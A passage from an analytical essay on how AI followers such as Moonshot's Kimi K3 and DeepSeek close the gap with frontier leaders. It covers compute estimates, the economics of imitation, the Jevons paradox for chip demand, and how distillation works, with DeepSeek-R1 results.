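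Estimates of K3's general capability also fell as more results came in. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* first converted its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index into an ECI score of 158.3, then recalculated it as 155.5 using Epoch AI's first test results and Moonshot's own. The essay puts Fable 5 at 160, 4.5 points higher. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that difference equals about four months of progress. K3 also launched 37 days after Fable 5, which brings the capability gap to about five months. With the first estimate, the gap would be less than three months.

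The 90% confidence interval for the revised score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, which means a gap of three to six and a half months even if Fable 5's score is exactly right. In *On Kimi K3*, on his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz put the gap at four months or more, with a median guess of six. He noted that K3's unofficial ECI score was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, so a very good model had arrived roughly on schedule.

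### What K3 took to train and run

Moonshot's launch announcement doesn't include a figure for K3's training compute, but a rough estimate is possible. Training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. K3 uses a small fraction of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). That comes to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, from K3's published configuration, that K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot used the same amount of text, training K3 took about 10^25 FLOP, just over three times as much as K2. Twice as much text would double that figure, and reinforcement learning would add to it.

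Moonshot also says that better architecture, training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. If so, Moonshot's effective compute grew at least eightfold in a year, or 16-fold if K3 was trained on twice as much text. That range includes the 13-fold yearly growth assumed earlier for the field's largest runs. Growing at that rate would keep Moonshot the same distance behind them.

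K3 is therefore weak evidence that followers can catch up very quickly through better algorithms. The claimed 2.5-fold gain is near the low end of the estimates, and Moonshot seems to have kept up partly by training a much larger model. Mowshowitz thinks the model's size explains many of K3's gains and expects it to be "a while before they can do it again".

When R1 came out, some services sold access to it for about a thirtieth of what OpenAI charged for o1. K3, the larger model, was not especially cheap to use. According to Alberto, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. A customer who switched to K3 would save about half if they had been using Opus 4.8, but only about a tenth if they had been using GPT-5.6 Sol.

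### Why following costs less

Just knowing that a result is possible helps others greatly in reproducing it. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, astonished biologists in late 2020. Outsiders knew its general design but not its exact architecture or training methods. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much compute.

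Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. After one runner broke the barrier, others believed they could too and trained accordingly. The analogy also fits o1 and R1, but the AlphaFold case shows the limits of working from hints. RoseTTAFold still scored ten points below AlphaFold 2 on the day DeepMind published its methods, and Epoch AI suspects that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient program overall.

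The follower also avoids many dead ends. To develop a reasoning model, a company has to design a training procedure, build the software for it, try variations on small models and then risk months of computing on a full-scale run. If the leader has shown that reinforcement learning on checkable problems works, the follower can skip the alternatives. It still has to run some experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI wouldn't spend so much on them if they could learn every detail from the leaders.

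Published papers and staff who change employers spread the details, though not always to the follower. DeepSeek described many of its methods in its V3 and R1 papers, so OpenAI and Anthropic could use them too. Alberto observes that researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area take trade secrets with them when they change employers, which keeps the American companies close to one another. Chinese companies gain less from these moves. Epoch AI estimates that early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is around twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and says that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

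Training material gets cheaper with age as well. Leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments. According to ChinaTalk, the suppliers often sell the same material more widely and for much less a few months later. ChinaTalk calls following closely "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. In its example, one of two otherwise identical companies waits and pays a tenth of the price. If the first company spent $100 million, the second gets the same training for $10 million and has $90 million left over. The savings help a company less if it can't buy advanced chips.

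A follower can also train on the leader's outputs, which Epoch AI considers the most promising of these shortcuts.

Epoch AI doubts that copying others' methods could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. It cites a study of ordinary companies in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2–3%. Epoch AI concedes that this spillover is hard to translate into training compute. The better argument is that the leader can copy too, so a new method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

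Copying also takes time. A follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own. If the leader's effective compute grows 13-fold a year, it nearly doubles in those three months. DeepSeek avoided part of this delay with R1 because it had just finished training V3 and only had to add the reasoning stage.

### Can a follower invent its way to the front?

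Learning from the leader helps a company catch up, but it needs better methods of its own to overtake the leader. The evidence is mixed on how much compute developing those methods takes.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 back to the papers that introduced them. For each paper, he estimated the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute.

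About half of the 36 methods took no more operations to develop than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and didn't require training a whole model. Barnett concluded that American export controls on chips were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

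Most of his caveats favour developers with more chips. Published papers leave out failed attempts, and many describe only the first small demonstration of an idea, before somebody spent far more to check that it worked in a large model. The catalogue can't include secret methods at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also weights every innovation equally, from minor adjustments to the transformer. But researchers with less compute would probably have designed smaller experiments and stopped the bad ones sooner.

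The compute needed to develop an innovation is rising too. For innovations that took a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the price performance of hardware improved only 1.3-fold, so the cost of a typical set of experiments roughly doubled each year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of R1's training.

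Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, argues the opposite. His team tested several improvements on a small version of GPT-2. Three of them work at any scale, and together they cut the compute needed 3.5-fold. Drawing on earlier research, the team estimated that the gain from the transformer is 10- to 50-fold in large models. Josephson says that DeepSeek trained V3 on so few chip-hours because of algorithmic improvements, and that the most important ones work best at scale.

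The transformer appears in both studies and helps reconcile them. Barnett estimates that its inventors at Google used 4 × 10^19 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of R1's training compute, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Inventing it took little compute, but its largest benefits appeared only in much bigger models. Similarly, when Noam Shazeer introduced multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, in 2019, he tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so few people could see how useful it would become.

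A follower can therefore have good ideas with few chips, but it will often struggle to tell which of them matter. Tom Davidson of Forethought has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s. On Barnett's figures, many useful ideas still need far less compute. But I expect the large discoveries to come mostly from companies that can test hundreds of ideas at a realistic size. Epoch AI notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

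One advantage of scarcity, Epoch AI suggests, is that a company short of compute has more reason to try risky methods that would save a lot of it. A failed attempt on the largest training runs would cost the leader many times as much. DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention and its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, came from this kind of research. But DeepSeek published both, and a follower that gives away its best ideas while the leaders keep theirs secret helps them stay ahead.

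### What followers earn and what leaders can charge

Following is cheap compared with leading, but so far it hasn't paid well. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, which says this is because it is hard to make money from models that anyone can download for free. CAISI (2026), in its assessment of GLM-5.2, reported that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Its revenue had doubled every year since 2022.

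Investors value followers at many times their current sales. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in mid-July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. After K3's success, Moonshot told its investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *On Kimi K3*. As long as investors remain this willing to fund them, followers can keep enlarging their training runs without earning much from earlier ones.

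The leader spends more than its followers and has to earn that money back before they catch up. Suppose it spends $2 billion on a model and makes an extra $400 million a month while nobody else can match it. It breaks even if followers take five months to catch up, gains $400 million if they take six, and loses $400 million if they take four.

That example assumes that the premium disappears as soon as a follower catches up, and that the leader sells only one model. But the leader often replaces its own product first. Moonshot's K3 came out 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and beat it on most of the tests Moonshot chose, at half the cost per task. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only 12 days after Opus 4.8, so customers who wanted its best model had already had a better option for five weeks.

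A follower also needs enough chips to serve the customers it wins. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it ran short of compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* in the newsletter genaiassembling. Customers can run the model themselves, but Moonshot recommends systems with at least 64 AI chips, so most would have to pay a hosting company. Some of the leader's lost revenue would then go to hosting companies, not Moonshot. ChinaTalk similarly argues that a slowdown in American development would cost American companies revenue without necessarily sending it to Chinese ones.

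Quick imitation could still give companies less reason to fund frontier AI development. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that companies invest too little in research when others can use the results without paying for them. Epoch AI applies this argument to AI, saying that leaders would have less incentive to run experiments if copying spared followers the cost. It also identifies research as the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, so followers would be saving on the largest expense.

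K3 came first for web-page coding in the Arena rankings. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the rankings, said K3 could force investors to rethink their assumptions if businesses increasingly choose free models. Mowshowitz expects K3 to lose to the top closed models in most direct comparisons and thinks it is too expensive to replace the smaller, cheaper open models.

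Both may be right about different customers. A business that mainly needs web pages has little reason to pay more for Fable 5 when voters prefer K3's work. One that needs advanced mathematics, or wants to find serious flaws in its software before an attacker does, still gets something from the leaders that K3 can't provide. The leaders can probably charge more for such work the longest, and they have the most to lose where a cheaper model already does everything the customer wants.

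## Whether cheaper AI raises the demand for large clusters

Many investors took R1 as a sign that AI developers would need fewer chips. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17% on 27 January 2025. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the biggest drop ever for an American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

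If those investors were right, greater efficiency would weaken a leader in two ways. Followers would reach old capabilities cheaply, and the leader's large cluster would lose much of its value because a small one could do the same work.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the best-known reply: "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He expected that as AI became more efficient and accessible, its use would "skyrocket, turning it into a commodity we just can't get enough of", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*. According to GeekWire, he posted this late on Sunday, before share prices fell, so he was responding to the excitement about DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts at Bank of America cited the same paradox on Tuesday. They expected businesses to adopt AI faster as chatbots and agents became smarter and cheaper.

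Nadella had a commercial reason to hope that people would use more AI as it got cheaper, since Microsoft sells computing power and was OpenAI's business partner. His prediction was also only about how much AI people would use. He made no claim about the size of training runs or which developer would be ahead.

### Jevons and coal

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*, about the fear that Britain would run out of coal. He argued that using coal more economically would increase consumption, and he called many people's hope that better engines and furnaces would make the supply last longer "a confusion of ideas."

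Jevons explained the mechanism with blast furnaces. An industry's coal consumption is the number of works multiplied by the coal each one burns. If furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. More furnaces open, iron gets cheaper and people buy more of it. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. He accepted that this might not happen within every industry, but he expected cheaper iron to stimulate other trades that burned coal too. In Scotland, ironmakers had cut the coal needed per ton of iron to less than a third, and their total coal consumption then rose tenfold.

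Efficiency also created new uses for coal. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." Engines became at least ten times as efficient in under a century, which made them worth using to drain mines, supply towns with water and drive factory machines.

Jevons made an exception for the coal that families burned at home, about a third of the total. He thought most of the coal they saved would remain for later generations. His paradox applied to industries whose products people would buy much more of if the price fell.

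### When efficiency saves the resource

Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect, and they measure it as the share of the expected saving that is lost. In an example from *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015), a more efficient air conditioner should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year, but its owner runs it more because cooling is cheaper. Consumption falls by only 9 kilowatt-hours, so the rebound is 10%. In the Jevons paradox, the rebound exceeds 100%, which means total consumption rises.

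The outcome can differ greatly between markets, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson contrasted food with air travel in NPR's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025). American farmers became far more productive during the twentieth century, but people didn't eat much more, and agriculture's share of the workforce fell from 40% to less than 2%. Jets also made pilots more productive, but people flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots.

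The idea began with energy, and economists still disagree about whether it holds there. The journalist David Owen has pointed out that as refrigerators became more efficient, they spread to hotel rooms and throughout petrol stations. Tim Harford, another journalist, replied that energy use per person in Britain has fallen by a third in his lifetime. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for the claim that efficiency raises total energy use. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, was less sure. His survey found that people usually respond only modestly when a particular use of energy becomes cheaper, but some recent studies of whole economies put the rebound at around 100%, which would mean that efficiency saves no energy in the end.

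The disagreement has lasted partly because the paradox is "extremely difficult to test empirically" (Sorrell, 2009, *Jevons' Paradox revisited*). Researchers can measure how much energy a country used, but they have to estimate how much it would have used without more efficient machines.

### How much demand has to grow

For AI, the outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of a unit of effective compute falls by a factor f and e is constant. Buyers then purchase f^e times as much, and each unit costs 1/f of what it did. Total spending therefore changes by a factor of:

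f^e × (1/f) = **f^(e−1)**

With a threefold fall in price, the results are:

| Elasticity (e) | Effective compute bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 0.33 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 0.58 times |
| 1 | 3 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 3 times |

When effective compute gets cheaper, people buy more of it if the price elasticity of demand is above zero, but they spend more on it only if the elasticity is above one. The use of AI could therefore grow rapidly while chipmakers' sales fall.

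Rules of thumb from energy research don't transfer well to changes this large. Gillingham and colleagues note that with an elasticity of 0.5, extra use offsets half of the saving from a small improvement. A threefold improvement would cut spending by 67% if use stayed the same. At the same elasticity, it cuts spending by 42%, so extra use offsets only 37% of the saving.

Spending on chips can also fall while the number of operations they perform rises, because hardware gets cheaper too. If software becomes three times as efficient in a year and chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, the price of effective compute falls by a factor of 4.2. At a demand elasticity of 0.9, spending then falls 13%, but the number of operations bought rises 21%. Nvidia's shareholders would lose money even though data centres did more computing. A compute lead depends on operations, so share prices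 are a poor guide to its value.

Jevons's Scottish figures imply an elasticity of about three if cheaper smelting explains the whole tenfold rise in coal use. That seems too high, because Britain was building railways and steamships during those decades and would have wanted much more iron anyway. Demand for AI is also growing for several reasons at once, so it is similarly hard to isolate the effect of lower costs.

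### Epoch AI's case for rising spending

Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but not with his analogy. It argued after the DeepSeek episode that no economic law makes efficiency raise consumption, and that energy is a weak guide to AI. In its view, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers replace one thing with another when their relative prices change. σ is above one if companies raise the ratio of AI to labour by more than 1% when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. AI's share of total spending then grows as its price falls. If σ is below one, its share shrinks.

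This is related to the price elasticity but differs from it, because σ describes the mix of things that people buy and e describes purchases of AI alone. In the simplest case, where a buyer divides a fixed budget between AI and everything else and σ is constant, the two are linked by:

e = σ − s(σ − 1)

Here s is the share of the budget that already goes to AI. Epoch AI put spending on all computing hardware at about 0.6% of GDP, and at such a small share e and σ are nearly equal. They would differ more if AI became a large part of the economy. With σ at 1.5 and a share of 60%, e would be only 1.2, and a fall in price to one third would multiply spending by about 1.25 instead of about 1.7.

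σ plays a similar role in energy research. In a growth model that Stern describes, the short-run rebound is σ divided by one minus energy's share of costs. Estimates of σ for energy lie between about 0.6 and 1. With σ at 0.7 and typical cost shares, the long-run rebound is 83%, so efficiency still saves some energy. AI would need a higher σ for the paradox to hold.

Epoch AI's historical evidence comes from computers. The economist William Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. More recently, spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms have improved quickly.

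Epoch AI itself raises the best objection, which also comes from the history of computers. After the dot-com crash in 2000, computing's share of GDP fell even though computation kept getting cheaper. For computers, σ seems to have been above one while new uses were appearing and below one after the market filled up, since people who already own a phone gain little from a second one. An estimate of σ from the early years of AI could go out of date in the same way.

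AI spending has risen as AI has become more efficient. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't establish that efficiency caused the increase. Over the same period, models became able to write software and hold long conversations, and investors became more willing to pay for larger models. Spending could have risen for those reasons even if cheaper compute alone would have reduced it.

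Epoch AI's largest projection assumes AI that can do all human work. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, roughly 100 times the share that goes to computing hardware, so replacing workers could in principle raise compute spending a hundredfold. But companies have no reason to pay the old wage for AI that costs much less to run. If competition pushed the price of the work down to a hundredth of the wage, spending would match the old wage bill only if customers bought 100 times as much work. Demand for some services might grow that much, though demand for tax returns probably wouldn't.

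Epoch AI expects efficiency to increase spending on compute if models keep gaining new abilities, particularly the ability to do whole jobs on a computer. If AI stalled at the level of the chatbots of early 2025, it would expect efficiency to reduce that spending once most people had the chatbot they wanted.

### Why developers might spend the savings

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a related argument in 2025 about developers instead of customers. He said that when training becomes more efficient, AI companies use the gain to build more capable models rather than keeping the same model and buying fewer chips.

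Amodei uses the term "compute multiplier" for an improvement that gives the same result for less money. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally about 10x. In his example, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2x multiplier lets a developer score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million.

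In that example, spending ten times as much raises the score by 20 percentage points. A developer that kept its $10 million budget after the improvement would therefore score about 46%, and one that kept its $100 million budget would score about 66%. These scores follow from the performance effect alone, but Amodei also expected budgets to rise.

Whether a larger budget makes sense depends on how the value of a model grows with effective compute. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and C the amount spent on training, so that effective compute is proportional to A × C. The developer chooses C to make the model's value minus its cost as large as possible. Three cases give different answers:

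| How value depends on effective compute | Best budget (C) | Effect of tripling efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want one fixed capability | Proportional to 1/A | Falls to a third |
| Logarithmic: k × ln(AC) | k, whatever A is | Unchanged |
| Power law: k × (AC)^α, with α below 1 | Proportional to A^(α/(1−α)) | Rises 1.6-fold at α = 0.3 |

In the logarithmic case, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of value. Tripling efficiency then raises the value of every possible run by the same amount, so it gives the developer no reason to choose a larger one. Under a power law with α = 0.3, a tenfold increase doubles the value, and a better algorithm makes the next dollar of compute more productive.

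The scores in Amodei's example rise logarithmically with spending. If revenue rose in proportion to the score, greater efficiency would not change the best amount to spend. His argument works only if later gains in score bring in more revenue per point than earlier ones. That is plausible for coding, where a model that finishes a whole project can replace far more paid work than one that needs help every hour. It is much less plausible for a chatbot that answers simple questions.

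Competition can push budgets up even when the extra performance is worth little to users. If most customers pay for whichever model is best, a developer that kept the savings from cheaper AI would lose customers to one that paid for a larger training run. Each company would then spend more without necessarily getting further ahead of the others.

### What the spending since 2025 shows

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the largest buyers of AI chips, made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware in 2026. Amazon and Alphabet then raised their plans. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon would spend about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its range to $195–205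 billion. Those two companies now plan to spend about as much in 2026 as all four did in 2025.

Nvidia's customers kept buying over the next year and a half, contrary to what investors who sold the stock had expected. But the figures don't prove that efficiency caused the growth. If the price of effective compute fell 4.2-fold between the two years, and that alone explained the 77% increase, the elasticity of demand would be about 1.4, and AI would be a case of the Jevons paradox.

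The same figures are also consistent with an elasticity of 0.5. In that case, the fall in price would have cut spending roughly in half, and demand at any given price must have grown 3.6-fold for other reasons, perhaps because models improved or companies feared falling behind. Determining whether falling prices or these other factors raised spending requires an estimate of what the four companies would have spent if efficiency had not improved.

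Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a gain in efficiency alone from one bundled with other changes, such as an air conditioner that is both smaller and more efficient. Only the response to efficiency alone is a pure rebound. AI developers almost always sell the bundle, since a new model tends to be both more capable and cheaper for a given task. A cleaner test would be to cut the price of an unchanged model and measure how much customers' spending on it rose.

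Capital spending is also a loose measure of demand for AI compute. It includes land and buildings, and in Amazon's case warehouses. The 2026 figures are plans based on what executives expect customers to want in later years. If chips are scarce, some of the increase may come from higher prices. The elasticity formula assumes that suppliers can meet any demand at the going price. When they can't, rising demand pushes up chip prices, and spending can grow much faster than the number of operations.

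### A smaller training run at OpenAI

Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. If so, a leading developer made a better model with a smaller training run, in a year when the large technology companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars. That would count against the view that efficiency leads to ever larger training runs.

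A new method can make a smaller training run the better choice for a while, because a developer could use the chips it doesn't need for its next flagship model to run experiments or serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models had a roughly tenfold gain in effective compute on some tests. With a gain that size, a developer could halve its training run and still get five times the effective compute on those tests.

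If the leader shrinks its largest run, its lead depends more on keeping its methods secret. Suppose that run goes from 16 times the size of the follower's to eight times, while a new method makes the leader ten times as efficient. The leader then has 80 times the follower's effective compute, and with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, the follower is about 20 months behind. Once the follower copies the method, as DeepSeek did within months of o1, the leader's advantage drops to eightfold and the gap to less than ten months.

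GPT-5 is one model from one company, and the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year over a longer period. But it shows that a developer's spending on chips can rise for a year or more without its next model using a larger training run.

### More chips, larger runs and longer leads

Cheaper AI could increase demand for chips without also leading to larger training runs or a lasting lead, so each of these predictions needs its own evidence. People who cite the Jevons paradox often treat all three as a single prediction.

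As AI gets cheaper, total spending on chips rises if demand is elastic enough, or if new uses appear faster than efficiency reduces the cost of the old ones. This is true whoever buys the chips and whatever they use them for. A million companies running a small, cheap model could keep demand for Nvidia's chips high even if nobody trained a larger one. The spending plans for 2026 support the claim that spending will rise in the short run, but computing's history after 2000 is a reason not to assume that the rise will last.

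Besides strong customer demand, a larger training run requires that an additional dollar produce more value there than in experiments, several smaller models or longer reasoning at run time. The developer also has to earn the money back before followers match the result, and the efficiency gain has to work at the largest scale. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's main innovations in V3, including its memory-saving form of attention, to improve very large models too, which gives leaders a reason to build them. Distillation, by contrast, mostly widens access to capabilities that already exist. If efficiency gains came mainly from distillation, the industry could use more chips every year while its largest training runs stopped growing.

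To keep its lead, the owner of the largest cluster has to expand its compute by at least the same percentage as its rivals, unless its methods improve faster than theirs. Growth in the whole market doesn't guarantee that. In a world with 100 units of compute, the leader might have 16, a follower one and everyone else 83. If demand then doubles the total to 200, and the leader expands to 24 units and the follower to three, the ratio between them falls from 16 to eight, even though the leader added eight units and the follower only two. If both use the same fraction of their chips for their largest runs, the capability gap shrinks from 13 months to about ten.

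Strong demand can also protect a leader when chips are scarce. A company with high revenue and long-term contracts can buy chips that a smaller rival can't afford, and export controls can keep a Chinese developer from buying the best ones at any price. If shortages like Moonshot's after the Kimi K3 launch persist, companies behind the leader will struggle to expand their training runs even when their models attract new customers.

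Ownership also complicates the comparison, because Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rent computing power to other companies, and a cluster that one of them builds may train a competitor's model. The owner earns rent whichever developer is ahead. Nadella's word "commodity" fits that business. Buyers of a commodity don't much care who supplies it, so the developer with the best model may no longer be able to charge extra for it, but a company selling computing power can still profit from high demand for AI.

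## How distillation lowers a follower's costs

A follower distills a leader's model by buying access to it and training its own model on the answers. The leader's model is called the teacher and the follower's is called the student.

Companies often distill their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models from its larger Gemini models, according to Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Google had to build the larger models first, but a follower can rent the leader's model and pay only for its answers.

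### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted smaller models that did nearly as well as large ones, to replace those too large to serve many users. They saw that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers contain useful information. Given a photo of a BMW, an image classifier may give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but still one many times higher than it gives "carrot". Ordinary training uses only the correct label, which leaves out this information about which objects resemble one another.

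A confident teacher gives the wrong labels probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the teacher's raw scores, z, by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. If the teacher's raw scores for the three labels were 10, 4 and 0, the student's targets would be:

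| Label | Ordinary training | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 100% | 99.7% | 70% |
| Garbage truck | 0% | 0.25% | 21% |
| Carrot | 0% | 0.005% | 9% |

The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher, then goes back to T = 1 for normal use.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities had shown how much the other digits looked like a 3.

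### Training on what the teacher writes

Language models also produce a probability for each possible next token. A customer who uses a model through an API, the paid connection between a company's software and the model, doesn't get enough of these probabilities to use the 2015 method. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that developers now collect the teacher's text and train the student to predict it. He considers this one way of making synthetic data.

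*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows mathematically that the two methods are closely related. Suppose a teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "so", 30% of being "thus" and 10% of being "hence". A student with full access gets all three probabilities at once, while a student with only the text sees one word per sample. Over many samples, the three words appear in about those proportions, so the text pushes the student in the same direction on average, but more text is needed.

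Text from a reasoning model also shows the student how to solve problems it couldn't solve alone. In reinforcement learning, the student has to find those solutions itself. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same accuracy reward, so the model learns nothing about how to get the answer right.

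If the student solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time. If studying a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to 20%, all 16 fail only 3% of the time. The student then wastes far less computation on problems it learns nothing from.

A teacher can help at other stages too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists writing new training text, cleaning existing data and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Almost any program can grade a sum, but judging whether a large piece of software still works after someone rewrites it in another language takes a capable model.

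Some distillation is accidental. DeepSeek found that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't add any on purpose.

None of these methods copies the teacher's parameters. Toner told the Senate that distillation works only as part of a larger training process, in which it can speed up or replace some steps. The follower still needs a capable base model, enough chips to train it and its own system for reinforcement learning.

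### The R1 experiment

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a detailed test of distillation. DeepSeek's researchers assembled 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. An intermediate version of the R1 model wrote the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly on mathematics and programming. The researchers sampled several answers to each question, kept only the correct ones and removed any that were hard to read. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.

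The researchers then trained six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on these examples. They went through the data two or three times and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. For comparison, they trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone. The table gives scores for some of the models on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

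| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics but well below it in science and programming, so it was not the better model overall. The choice of base model mattered as well as its size. A distilled Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, slightly less than the Qwen student with less than half as many parameters.

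Reinforcement learning alone took much more work than distillation and gave worse results. The 32-billion-parameter model trained for over 10,000 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or more than five million attempts in total. The distilled version trained on 800,000 worked examples and scored 26 percentage points higher on AIME 2024.

Small models had even more trouble without a teacher. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved to 22.3%, but the distilled student of the same size reached 55.5%, though its newer base model also helped.

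The comparison tests only one company's recipe for reinforcement learning, which other developers may have improved on since. But Alibaba reported a similar advantage for distillation with its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that distillation took 1,800 chip-hours and reinforcement learning 17,920, and that the distilled model scored higher on AIME 2024. In Alibaba's method, the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. The developer therefore generally needs the teacher's parameters, so the teacher must be its own model or an open-weight one. The tenfold saving also excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

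### The price of the examples

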